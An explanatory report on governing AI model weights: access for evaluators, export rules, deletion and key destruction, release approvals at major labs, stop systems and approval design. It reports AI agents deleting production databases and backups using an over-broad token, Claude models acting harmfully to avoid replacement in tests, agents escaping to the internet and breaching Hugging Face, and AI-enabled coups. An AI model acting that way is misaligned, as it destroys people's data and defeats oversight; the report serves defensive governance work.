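Approval rules at the cloud company offer only limited protection. A developer can require by contract that two of the company's employees attend any repair to its machines, but a senior executive who wanted the weights could instruct both of them. RAND also recommends, from SL3, machines that no other customer shares and a network dedicated to sensitive data. At SL4 it recommends at least a separate room for the developer's equipment, and it suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the requirements.

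### Copies for evaluators and customers

Developers also give outside evaluators access to unreleased models so they can look for dangerous abilities. For example, Apollo Research tests whether models pursue hidden aims, and METR measures how much work models can do unaided. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the risks of this access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence research institute. They drew on 39 experts and three workshops, with support from Google.

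They distinguish three depths of access. Black-box access only lets an evaluator question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, training data and development documents. Their list of seven risks includes model theft and three others that bear directly on approvals: accidental exposure, stolen logins, and access that lasts after the evaluation ends.

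An evaluator can see the weights without holding a copy of them, either by working in the developer's isolated room or by running code on a server with a strict output limit. The developer then approves a session and makes no new copy. But evaluators may not want the developer to see their test questions, because the developer could use them to train its next model to pass. A protected area on the chip could hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. A white paper by Anthropic on confidential inference, which means running a model inside such an area, also treats protecting the user's data and protecting the model as separate aims.

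If the evaluator does need the model on its own machines, the transfer can follow the same steps as the one to cloud B. The evaluator should name a person to approve the destination, so that one stolen login isn't enough to request a copy. The register entry should include the evaluation's end date, after which the key service stops releasing the key. Hurel and colleagues recommend time-limited access to only what the test needs, and they assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both.

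Some customers want to run a model on their own premises, perhaps because they aren't allowed to send their data to anyone else. The developer can deliver encrypted files and have the key service release the key only to approved software, for a day at a time. If Mistral's early customer had received its copy this way, its employee could have leaked only unreadable files. A customer that cuts the connection to the key service can keep using the model until its machines restart or the software shuts itself down.

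But the customer owns the machines and can take them apart in private. Thiergart and colleagues also note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so an attacker could target either component. They want AI chips that do both themselves, and advise companies to press chip makers now because such features take years to develop. Until such chips exist, a developer that sends its best model to a customer's building should assume it is trusting the customer with the weights.

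### Export licences

It briefly seemed that some of these transfers would also need the US government's approval. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights to any country, re-export them, or transfer them within a foreign country, so even a move between two clouds in the same foreign city could have required one.

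The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, reasoned that stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere at once, unlike stolen chips, which have to be smuggled. This concern applies equally to internal approvals. Because of it, the bureau saw some risk even in sending weights to a close ally. It planned to judge applications by the destination, the model's performance, and the security measures the recipient accepted.

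The control had wide exceptions. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The control did not apply to openly published models, or to closed models weaker than the best open ones, even if their training had passed the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies could also let foreign customers use a model through an online service without new permission, since the weights stayed where they were.

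Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that the department should have submitted its decision not to enforce it to Congress.

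The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule in November, noting that it had never been enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the replacement took effect on 19 November. It focuses on advanced chips and on foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The department keeps broader export powers, which it used in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks.

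A licence requirement would have added an approver who doesn't work for the company. That matters most when the company's leaders want the transfer, because an official can refuse a chief executive when employees may be afraid to. Officials may also know things about a foreign recipient that the developer doesn't. Officials would not have checked the hash, the address or the key release, and the requirement would not have stopped thieves, who wouldn't apply for a licence. Officials also take far longer than colleagues to approve a request, so a licence would suit a decision to open a new site abroad better than each copy sent there.

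With no such rule in force, a developer can build part of the check into its own system. The copying service can hold a list of permitted countries and block copies to any address outside them, and changing the list can require approval from the company's lawyers as well as its security staff.

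## Deleting weights

Someone can delete weights the developer still needs, by mistake or out of spite. A developer that wants to destroy a model might miss a copy and believe the model is gone. Each extra backup makes accidental loss less likely but complete destruction harder.

Someone approving a deletion needs to know what will remain. The best check is to restore another copy, compare its hash with the register, and ask the model a few questions. NIST's control on destroying backups calls for two people with the skill to judge the request. They can refuse when in doubt, because storing two terabytes in an ordinary cloud costs only tens of dollars a month.

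### Storage that nobody can alter

The strongest protection against deletion is storage that keeps a file until a set date, no matter who tries to delete it. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In compliance mode, nobody, including the root user, can delete a locked file or shorten the lock. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. AWS's web console sends the override by default, so an administrator with that permission can delete a locked file by accident. A customer can also place a legal hold, which has no end date, but any one user with the right permission can lift it.

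Compliance mode has no approvers for an attacker to bribe or deceive. Because it is also inflexible, a developer could lock a model's backup for 90 days at a time and have a program extend the lock every month. To delete the backup, the developer would stop the extensions and wait for the lock to expire. One engineer could also quietly stop the program, so an alarm should notify security staff when a lock has fewer than 50 days left.

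The lock does not stop someone from deleting the files by deleting the whole AWS account, so the backup belongs in a separate account whose root login takes two people to use. The lock also does not protect the encryption key, and if somebody destroys the key, the weights cannot be decrypted.

### Destroying the key

Destroying the encryption key deletes every encrypted copy of a model at once, including copies on forgotten disks and in other clouds. Google calls data in this state "crypto-shredded". A saboteur could use this method as easily as the developer, so cloud companies impose a waiting period during which the customer can still recover the key.

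| Service | Shortest wait | Default | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Google Cloud Key Management Service | 24 hours | 30 days | 120 days |
| Microsoft Azure Key Vault | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Microsoft lets people destroy a deleted key before the wait ends unless the customer has turned on purge protection. Google fixes the wait when the customer creates the key, according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, so nobody can shorten it later for that key. Customers of AWS and Google can also set a minimum wait for their whole organisation.

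A waiting period helps only if somebody notices the pending deletion. AWS disables a key as soon as somebody schedules its deletion, so programs that need the key fail, and customers can set an alarm for attempts to use it. But machines already running the model have the weights in memory and may not need the key until they restart, perhaps after the waiting period has ended. The alarm should therefore go off when somebody schedules the deletion, and should reach people outside that person's team.

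Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* advises customers to disable a key first and watch the logs for failures. If a process runs once a quarter, the key should stay disabled until that process has run successfully. By the same reasoning, a backup key that staff use only in a yearly recovery test should stay disabled for a year before anyone destroys it.

Two people should have to approve destroying a key, but any one member of a larger group should be able to cancel it during the waiting period, as with a delayed export.

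### Three lost shares

A developer may prefer to keep its backup key outside any cloud, split by secret sharing among five people so that any three can rebuild it. Suppose that over three years, one holder leaves the company and throws their share away, a flood ruins a second share, and a third holder forgets the passphrase protecting theirs. The two remaining shares cannot rebuild the key, so nobody can ever read the encrypted files, even though they are intact. These losses have the same effect as a deletion that nobody approved, and the developer may not find out until it needs the backup.

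If each of the five holders has a 5 per cent chance of losing their share in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least three lose theirs is about 0.12 per cent. Over five years without checks, each holder's chance of loss grows to 23 per cent and the chance of losing the model to 8 per cent. If the developer checks every share once a year and issues a new set when one is missing, the five-year risk of losing the model falls to about 0.6 per cent.

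In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to nullify an online election because one of three trustees lost their part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the results (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association will now require only two of the three parts, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). It can hold another vote, but a developer that loses its weights this way cannot get the same model by training again.

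In a k-of-n scheme, k shares recover the key, and the key is lost once n − k + 1 shares are gone, because fewer than k remain. Since k and n − k + 1 add up to n + 1, raising one lowers the other for a given n.

| Rule | Shares that recover the model | Lost shares that delete it | Chance of losing that many in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
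| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 23% |

The same thresholds apply when the developer destroys a model on purpose. Under 2-of-5, four holders must destroy every copy of their shares, because anyone with two shares can recover the model. Under 4-of-5, only two holders need to do so, but two malicious holders could also destroy the model against the developer's wishes. A low threshold is therefore better for a model the developer intends to keep, and a high one is better for a model it may have to destroy.

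A developer can reduce the risk of accidental loss by making a second encrypted backup and dividing its key among a different group of five. If the groups fail independently, the yearly chance of losing both backups under 3-of-5 is about one in 750,000, compared with one in 860 for a single group. But a thief could then target either group, and deleting the weights deliberately would require destroying both backups.

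### Deletions that nobody approved

In May 2024 Google's cloud business deleted much of the computing environment of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), it deleted one of the fund's several private clouds, which was spread over two zones, though press reports often said it had deleted UniSuper's account. Google staff had set up the private cloud in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. The system treated the blank as a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the year ended. It sent no warning, because it warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

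iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reported that UniSuper's online services were down for nine days. The fund rebuilt them from backups. Google credits both backups in its own storage service and third-party backup software. TechSpot notes that UniSuper at first said its backups at Google were also gone, and that it had to rely on the third-party ones. On either account, the data survived because a copy existed outside the system that deleted the rest.

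Google says its staff followed the internal control protocols. Requiring two people to approve each deletion request would not have helped, because nobody made a request. The approval has to apply to the deletion itself, whatever triggers it. An expiry date in a register of model copies should therefore prompt someone to decide whether to delete the copy, and should never trigger the deletion automatically.

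AI agents have since caused deletions much faster. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. The freeze did not stop the agent because it could still make changes.

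In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that its founder, Jeremy Crane, said a single command also wiped the backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the trouble began with an error in a test environment, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

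Railway, the company that hosted the database, recovered it. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account, far more than the work required. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The agent's command also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and it has now extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and to backups.

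A delay alone would have saved PocketOS, because its service stopped within seconds and someone would have investigated in time. Nobody would notice the loss of a retired model's only backup so quickly, and a 48-hour delay could run out over a weekend. The developer needs a second person's approval to delete weights that no machine is using, since it cannot count on an outage to reveal a mistake.

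### When the developer wants the model gone

Most deletions of weights should be routine removals of copies that nobody needs any more, for example because evaluators have finished their tests or a data centre has closed. One approver is enough for these if the deletion service checks the register and blocks any request that would leave fewer than, say, three tested copies.

A developer might also judge a model too dangerous to keep. Deleting it prevents anyone from stealing it and future managers from deciding to release it. But researchers can then no longer study what went wrong, and the company still has the data and code to train something similar. A more cautious step is to remove the model from every machine, keep one encrypted copy, and divide the key so that people outside the company hold enough shares to block its use. The developer can still destroy the key later.

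Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, gave such an order to the political data company Cambridge Analytica. It later did the same to Everalbum, which made a photo storage app. The FTC (2021) said Everalbum had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition.

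The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric data. The company also had to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to keep, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, but it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once that requirement ended, it had 30 days to confirm that it had destroyed this material too.

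An order like this can conflict with the safeguards against accidental deletion. If a developer has locked its encrypted files for a year and set Google's longest waiting period, 120 days, before the key is destroyed, it cannot meet a 90-day deadline by deleting either one. A developer should choose a waiting period that is long enough to catch a saboteur but well short of such a deadline, and 30 days meets both conditions.

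When a regulator has ordered the deletion, the approvers cannot overrule the order, but they can check which models it covers and whether a lawsuit requires the company to keep any of them. One approver should therefore be a company lawyer.

The FTC may be using this remedy less. Law360 reported in spring 2026 that such orders had been common under its former chair, Lina Khan, in settlements with companies such as General Motors, Weight Watchers and Amazon. The FTC's March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid ordered no deletion, although the FTC alleged that OkCupid had improperly shared nearly three million users' photos. The AI company Clarifai, which had received the photos and which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, deleted them anyway and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models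 there had been (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026).

### Showing that no copy is left

Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. Even for a single disk, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) says only that wiping makes recovery "infeasible for a given level of effort". A sworn statement of deletion gives the signer a strong reason to be careful, but an executive who signs one usually relies on what the engineers report.

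Better evidence of deletion requires encrypting the weights from the first day of training. If they are encrypted every time they are written to disk and the key never leaves an HSM, destroying the key makes every stray copy unreadable. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-88*, a summary of an earlier edition of the guide, lists encryption from the first write among its requirements, along with destroying every copy of the key, including backups, recovery copies and copies held by third parties. The method fails if a training run saved even one unencrypted snapshot after a crash.

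Backups of encryption keys are easy to miss. Some customers keep their AWS keys in their own CloudHSM devices. AWS warns that it does not delete keys from those devices' backups, so a device restored from a backup may contain the deleted key. Google Cloud says that key material can remain in its systems for up to 45 days after the scheduled destruction. In the PocketOS case, the customer believed its data was gone, but the host could still recover it. The same outcome would be a failure for a company ordered to destroy a model.

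The developer must also find any models derived from the one being deleted. Researchers routinely train a model further for a particular task, or round its weights to make it smaller, and the resulting models have different hashes and may be encrypted with different keys. The phrase "in whole or in part" in the Everalbum order would seem to cover them. A register of copies should therefore record which model each new one came from.

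Before anyone signs a statement, the developer could hire outside testers, give them administrator access and the cloud company's help, and ask them to recover the model. If they failed, a stolen copy could still exist, but the key service's log at least narrows the search to the machines that received the key.

### Promises to keep weights

Some developers have begun to promise not to delete weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs, though much remained to be done. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement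 process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if their weights are not deleted. It also says, most speculatively, that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

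The promise requires the company to guard every old model indefinitely. However, the company can keep a retired model encrypted and offline, and thieves have less reason to steal it as openly published models overtake it. Neglect is a greater danger than theft, because over decades the people who hold shares of the key will leave and the software that runs the model will stop working on new machines. The yearly recovery test therefore has to include running the model.

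The promise doesn't cover a model that Anthropic stops developing before it is released or widely used inside the company, so Anthropic could destroy a model that proved too dangerous in early tests without breaking the promise. For models the promise does cover, the text lists no exceptions and doesn't identify anyone who could approve one. A court order would override the promise. For any other exception, Anthropic could use its existing procedure for changing its safety policy, which requires the board's approval. The two people who approve the deletion in the storage system should then have to see the board's written decision, and the company should announce the exception some months before the deletion, while it can still reverse the decision.

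## Deciding to release a model

A developer can release a model as a service, run by itself or a cloud company, that gives customers only the answers. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can switch off the service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What a developer can take back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access. If the weights had been public, people could have kept running the faulty version, and the new monitoring would have covered only OpenAI's own copy.

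Withdrawing a service does not undo what people have already done with it. Someone may have saved the model's instructions for an attack. A rival may have collected many answers and trained its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. OpenAI looks for users who do this, but it cannot get the answers back. A release therefore becomes harder to reverse the longer the service runs.

A service also lets the developer widen access in steps. OpenAI offers some of its strongest cyber defence and life sciences capabilities only to experts it has vetted, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Weights shared for a small trial can leak to the public at any time, as happened after Meta gave LLaMA to selected researchers.

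### How many people should agree

Suppose a developer would withdraw a hosted model after two weeks because of a dangerous flaw, but people would misuse a published copy of it for two years. At the same rate of misuse, the published copy does 52 times as much harm. To keep the expected harm equal, the approval process for publishing has to let through 1/52 as many bad models as the process for hosting.

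If each additional reviewer independently misses one bad model in five, two more reviewers reduce the number that get through by a factor of 25, and three reduce it by a factor of 125. Publishing would then need three more reviewers than the service does. These figures are invented, and a developer might estimate a much shorter period of misuse for a model that others will soon overtake.

The calculation fails if the reviewers all rely on the same evidence, as the four crews at Minot relied on the same mistaken belief about the missiles. If the company's tests fail to detect that a model can help make a weapon, four people who read the results will probably all approve the release. At least one reviewer should therefore run separate tests or commission them from outsiders. That reviewer should not report to the person who wants the release or earn a bonus when it happens.

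Reviewers also refuse good models. If each wrongly refuses one in ten, a rule that four must all agree blocks about a third of the good ones. Supporters of open publication point out that the delay hurts researchers and small companies, and that refusing achieves little when a rival has already published an equally capable model. The second point is a good reason for a lighter procedure when comparable weights are already public. Otherwise, waiting is usually the less harmful mistake, because the developer can still publish a month later.

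### Who can refuse at the main companies

Most large developers have a written policy on dangerous models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the elements these policies share, meaning internal and external oversight "designed to encourage" a company to follow its policy. The policies differ in whether anyone can stop the chief executive from releasing a model.

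Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the company's Risk Reports and make the final decision on plans to develop or deploy models. Approving such decisions is one of the officer's duties, so on paper the officer can block a release. But the policy's governance rules include no procedure for resolving disagreements between the chief executive and the officer, and they do not prevent the chief executive from replacing the officer.

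Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision. Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. The chief executive and the officer have the final say on the report that makes this argument, so they can influence whether the board gets a vote. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February version, describes a lower threshold, under which approval is needed if the decision is even "partly based" on marginal risk. In a close case, the two wordings could lead to different conclusions about whether approval is needed.

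Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can currently criticise a release in public but cannot delay it. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so customers may be using a model before the review appears. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

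OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, the model runs in isolation. In internal deployment, staff use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. In external deployment, customers use it. 日本時事新聞 reports that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, and that OpenAI will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. The review before staff use matters because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

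Under Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes all final decisions on deployment. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group or decide without it. They also appoint its members, for one-year terms, and its chair.

OpenAI's chief executive can decide to release a model without anyone's prior consent, just as a US president can order a nuclear launch. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. This is a useful check on a model offered as a service, but it is nearly useless for published weights, because other people will have the files by the time the board reverses the decision. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025.

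The board's power also depends on whether the staff accept it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's rules may soon change. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still referred to Appendix B for deployment decisions, but in August the company announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI's next model seemed close to the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack ability.

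People inside the company also produce most of the evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November OpenAI began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their work gives the chief executive a second source of evidence, but they would have a say in the decision only if the release rules required their agreement.

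Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model nears a dangerous level of ability, the company draws up a response plan that "appropriate" governance bodies must approve. The framework names three internal councils as examples but does not specify which must agree. A council with this power can block a plan, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. But the council's members work for Google, so the company's leaders can replace them.

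Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, had reviewers from several fields examine the remaining risk. A leadership team then approved the release, asked for more testing, or required more safeguards, and the reviewers had no veto. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models at the time, so a few senior people could approve an irreversible release.

### Making the publishing system check

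All these policies are instructions to people, so a company can follow its policy perfectly for years and still have a publishing system that would release a model on one engineer's command.

OpenAI's governance framework lists multi-party approval, encryption and logging among the protections for unreleased weights. The approval requirement controls who can access the files, while the decision to release a model goes separately through the advisory group and the chief executive. If the two processes aren't connected, an engineer with a colleague's approval could copy a model to a public server even though the leaders never agreed to release it.

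A signed release record could connect the reviewers' approval to the model that customers use. It would contain the hash of the weights, the version of the filters and monitoring that must run with them, the permitted audience, an expiry date, and the signatures of everyone whose consent the policy requires. The software that loads models for customers would verify the record and would not start without it. The record has to cover the safeguards as well as the weights, because the reviewers approved a model with its filters on, and an engineer might switch them off to fix a slow response.

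This works for a service because the developer runs the software that does the checking. But to publish weights, a developer usually uploads them to a site run by someone else, such as Hugging Face. The site checks only that the upload comes from the developer's account, so anyone with that account's access token can publish any file they have. The developer therefore has to do its own check where the weights leave its storage. The copying service described earlier can hold the token, so that no employee has it, and upload the weights only when it has a valid release record.

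The service can first upload the weights to a private page on the site. Two people can then download the files from there, compare the hash, and confirm that this is the safety-trained model. Developers often keep an earlier version, from before safety training, in the same storage, and publishing that one by mistake would be irreversible. After these checks, a final approval makes the page public.

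### One person to stop, several to start

Starting a model requires approval because a wrong start can do lasting harm. Stopping one by mistake loses some work or causes an outage, but the developer can restart it from the same weights. The same reasoning justifies requiring more people to publish weights but only one, or even none, to stop a model.

The other reason to let any one person order a stop is speed. Suppose ten people are on call at night, each with an even chance of answering. If one person is enough, the chance that nobody answers is about one in 1,000. If two must agree, the chance that too few answer is about eleven times as high, and even when two do answer, the model keeps running while the first person looks for the second.

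OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to stop research jobs. It covers training, testing and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. That software reuses a recent answer for a short time instead of checking on every request, which accounts for the 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

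The check sits in the software that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgets to build a stop button into a program. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody disables or tampers with it, the software fails closed, meaning it refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. An attacker who brings Control Room down therefore stops the research but gains nothing else. Failing closed suits research, where the harm from a pause is lost time and money. A public service that hospitals or banks depend on would need more care, and OpenAI has separate procedures for taking the models behind such services offline.

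The 35 seconds begin only after a person or program decides to stop. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. Letting someone stop the job on suspicion, without first establishing what had happened, would have saved most of that time, while a faster switch would have saved little.

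OpenAI's monitoring can now pause some jobs without anyone's approval, including when it detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This works only if the monitoring is on, and it was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. Constantin reports that the newer monitoring uses about 20 per cent extra computing power and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A manager under pressure to save money might turn it off for models that seem harmless, so switching it off should need a second person's approval.

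A low threshold for stopping invites misuse by a prankster, a saboteur or an employee with a grudge. The company can limit the damage by recording who ordered each stop and by making sure that a stop never deletes anything. It should not let one manager cancel a stop, because the manager who most wants the job to continue is the likeliest to do so. A developer could set its thresholds roughly like this:

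| Act | Can the developer undo it? | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Letting staff use a new model | Mostly | Two people, one from outside the team that built it |
| Offering it as a service | In part | An executive and a safety officer, either of whom can refuse |
| Publishing the weights | No | Four or more, including someone whom the chief executive cannot dismiss |
| Stopping a model | Yes | Any one person on duty, or an automatic monitor |
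| Restarting it after a safety stop | Mostly | The same people as for the original start |

### Governments as a further party

In 2026 the US government took part in some of these decisions. A June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licence requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

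The order to Anthropic could work because the company offered the models as services. If Anthropic had published the weights, officials could have punished the company but could not have withdrawn the models. A government that wants a say over the release of weights therefore needs to have it before they are published.

The case for requiring outside approval is partly the same as for export licences: officials can safely refuse a chief executive and may know about threats that the company does not. A rule that applies to every developer also removes the excuse that a cautious company will only lose ground to a careless one. Anthropic accepts much of this argument, and in its policy it recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. It suggests that standards bodies or auditors could do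 some of this work voluntarily until then.

The first argument against this power is that officials could misuse it. A government could delay a release by a company that had criticised it, or favour a company whose owners were friendly. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, since as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, according to The Information. Officials might also want to keep a capable model for their own use while denying it to everyone else. Few agencies have staff who can judge a frontier model in 30 days. Companies also have to secure any access they give agencies, because a thief could steal a model through a careless agency.

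Some of these problems are smaller if the outside key covers only the publication of weights more capable than those already public. Officials can test such a model by asking it questions, without holding a copy. It is harder to decide what should happen when the agency doesn't reply. If silence means consent, an understaffed office may let dangerous models through, but if it means refusal, an official can block a release without giving a reason. A deadline for refusing in writing, with a right of appeal to a court, would force the agency to give its reasons. If the agency misses the deadline, publication could still wait for the court's decision, since a short delay does little harm.

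### Uses that one leader should not approve alone

A model can give its owner great power without being released. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that people who seized power in the past needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse, and that AI systems able to do the same work would remove that check. They worry about systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the strongest abilities. They propose rules against helping anyone seize power, which would also bind the heads of companies and governments, and they want more people to share control over the strongest systems.

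One proposed rule would require several people to approve high-stakes uses of a model inside the company. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are similar and would restrict even the chief executive. They include an internal usage policy and cover unauthorized changes to models and internal tools, which have fewer restrictions than the public product.

An approval system only works if the company defines which uses need approval. These clearly include running a model with its safeguards removed and changing the aims that training gives it. They also include running a model at large scale. In one project, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. One person who can start a project of that size directs more agents than most companies have employees. Approvers could agree to the task, the number of agents and the tools they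 may use, and the system could block any agents beyond that number.

Critics can fairly object that anyone plotting to seize power would hide the plan by splitting it into small, dull tasks that each fall below the approval threshold. Approvals also delay research, and a company with thousands of large runs a month would soon approve them by habit. A chief executive who appoints the approvers can appoint friends. Requiring five signatures can also weaken accountability, because a board can hold one chief executive responsible for a bad decision, while each of five signers can blame the other four.

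Monitoring how people use the models would help with the first objection, because it doesn't rely on anyone to declare a high-stakes use. Anthropic plans to collect records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. Small tasks that look innocent one at a time may form a pattern when read together. But if the people who receive the alerts report to the chief executive, the chief executive can ignore the warnings or have them dropped. Anthropic's policy already requires that a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer reach at least one board member. Alerts about the chief executive should also go directly to the board, and if the chief executive controls the board, they would have to go to someone outside the company.

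## Approvers who do not look, or are shown the wrong thing

A second approver protects model weights only by noticing when a request is wrong. AI developers have published little about how often their approvers do so. Hospitals have studied a similar safeguard for years, because many require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them.

### How much a second nurse catches

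In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. In 92.5 per cent of these, the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the dose they had calculated. In another 6.5 per cent, the check was incomplete or missing. Only 36 doses, or 1 per cent, got an independent check, in which the second nurse works out the answer alone.

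Where the policy required a check, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data were consistent with anything from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The comparison was weak because nurses had left only 231 of these doses without a full check, and the 36 independent checks were too few to show how well independent checking works.

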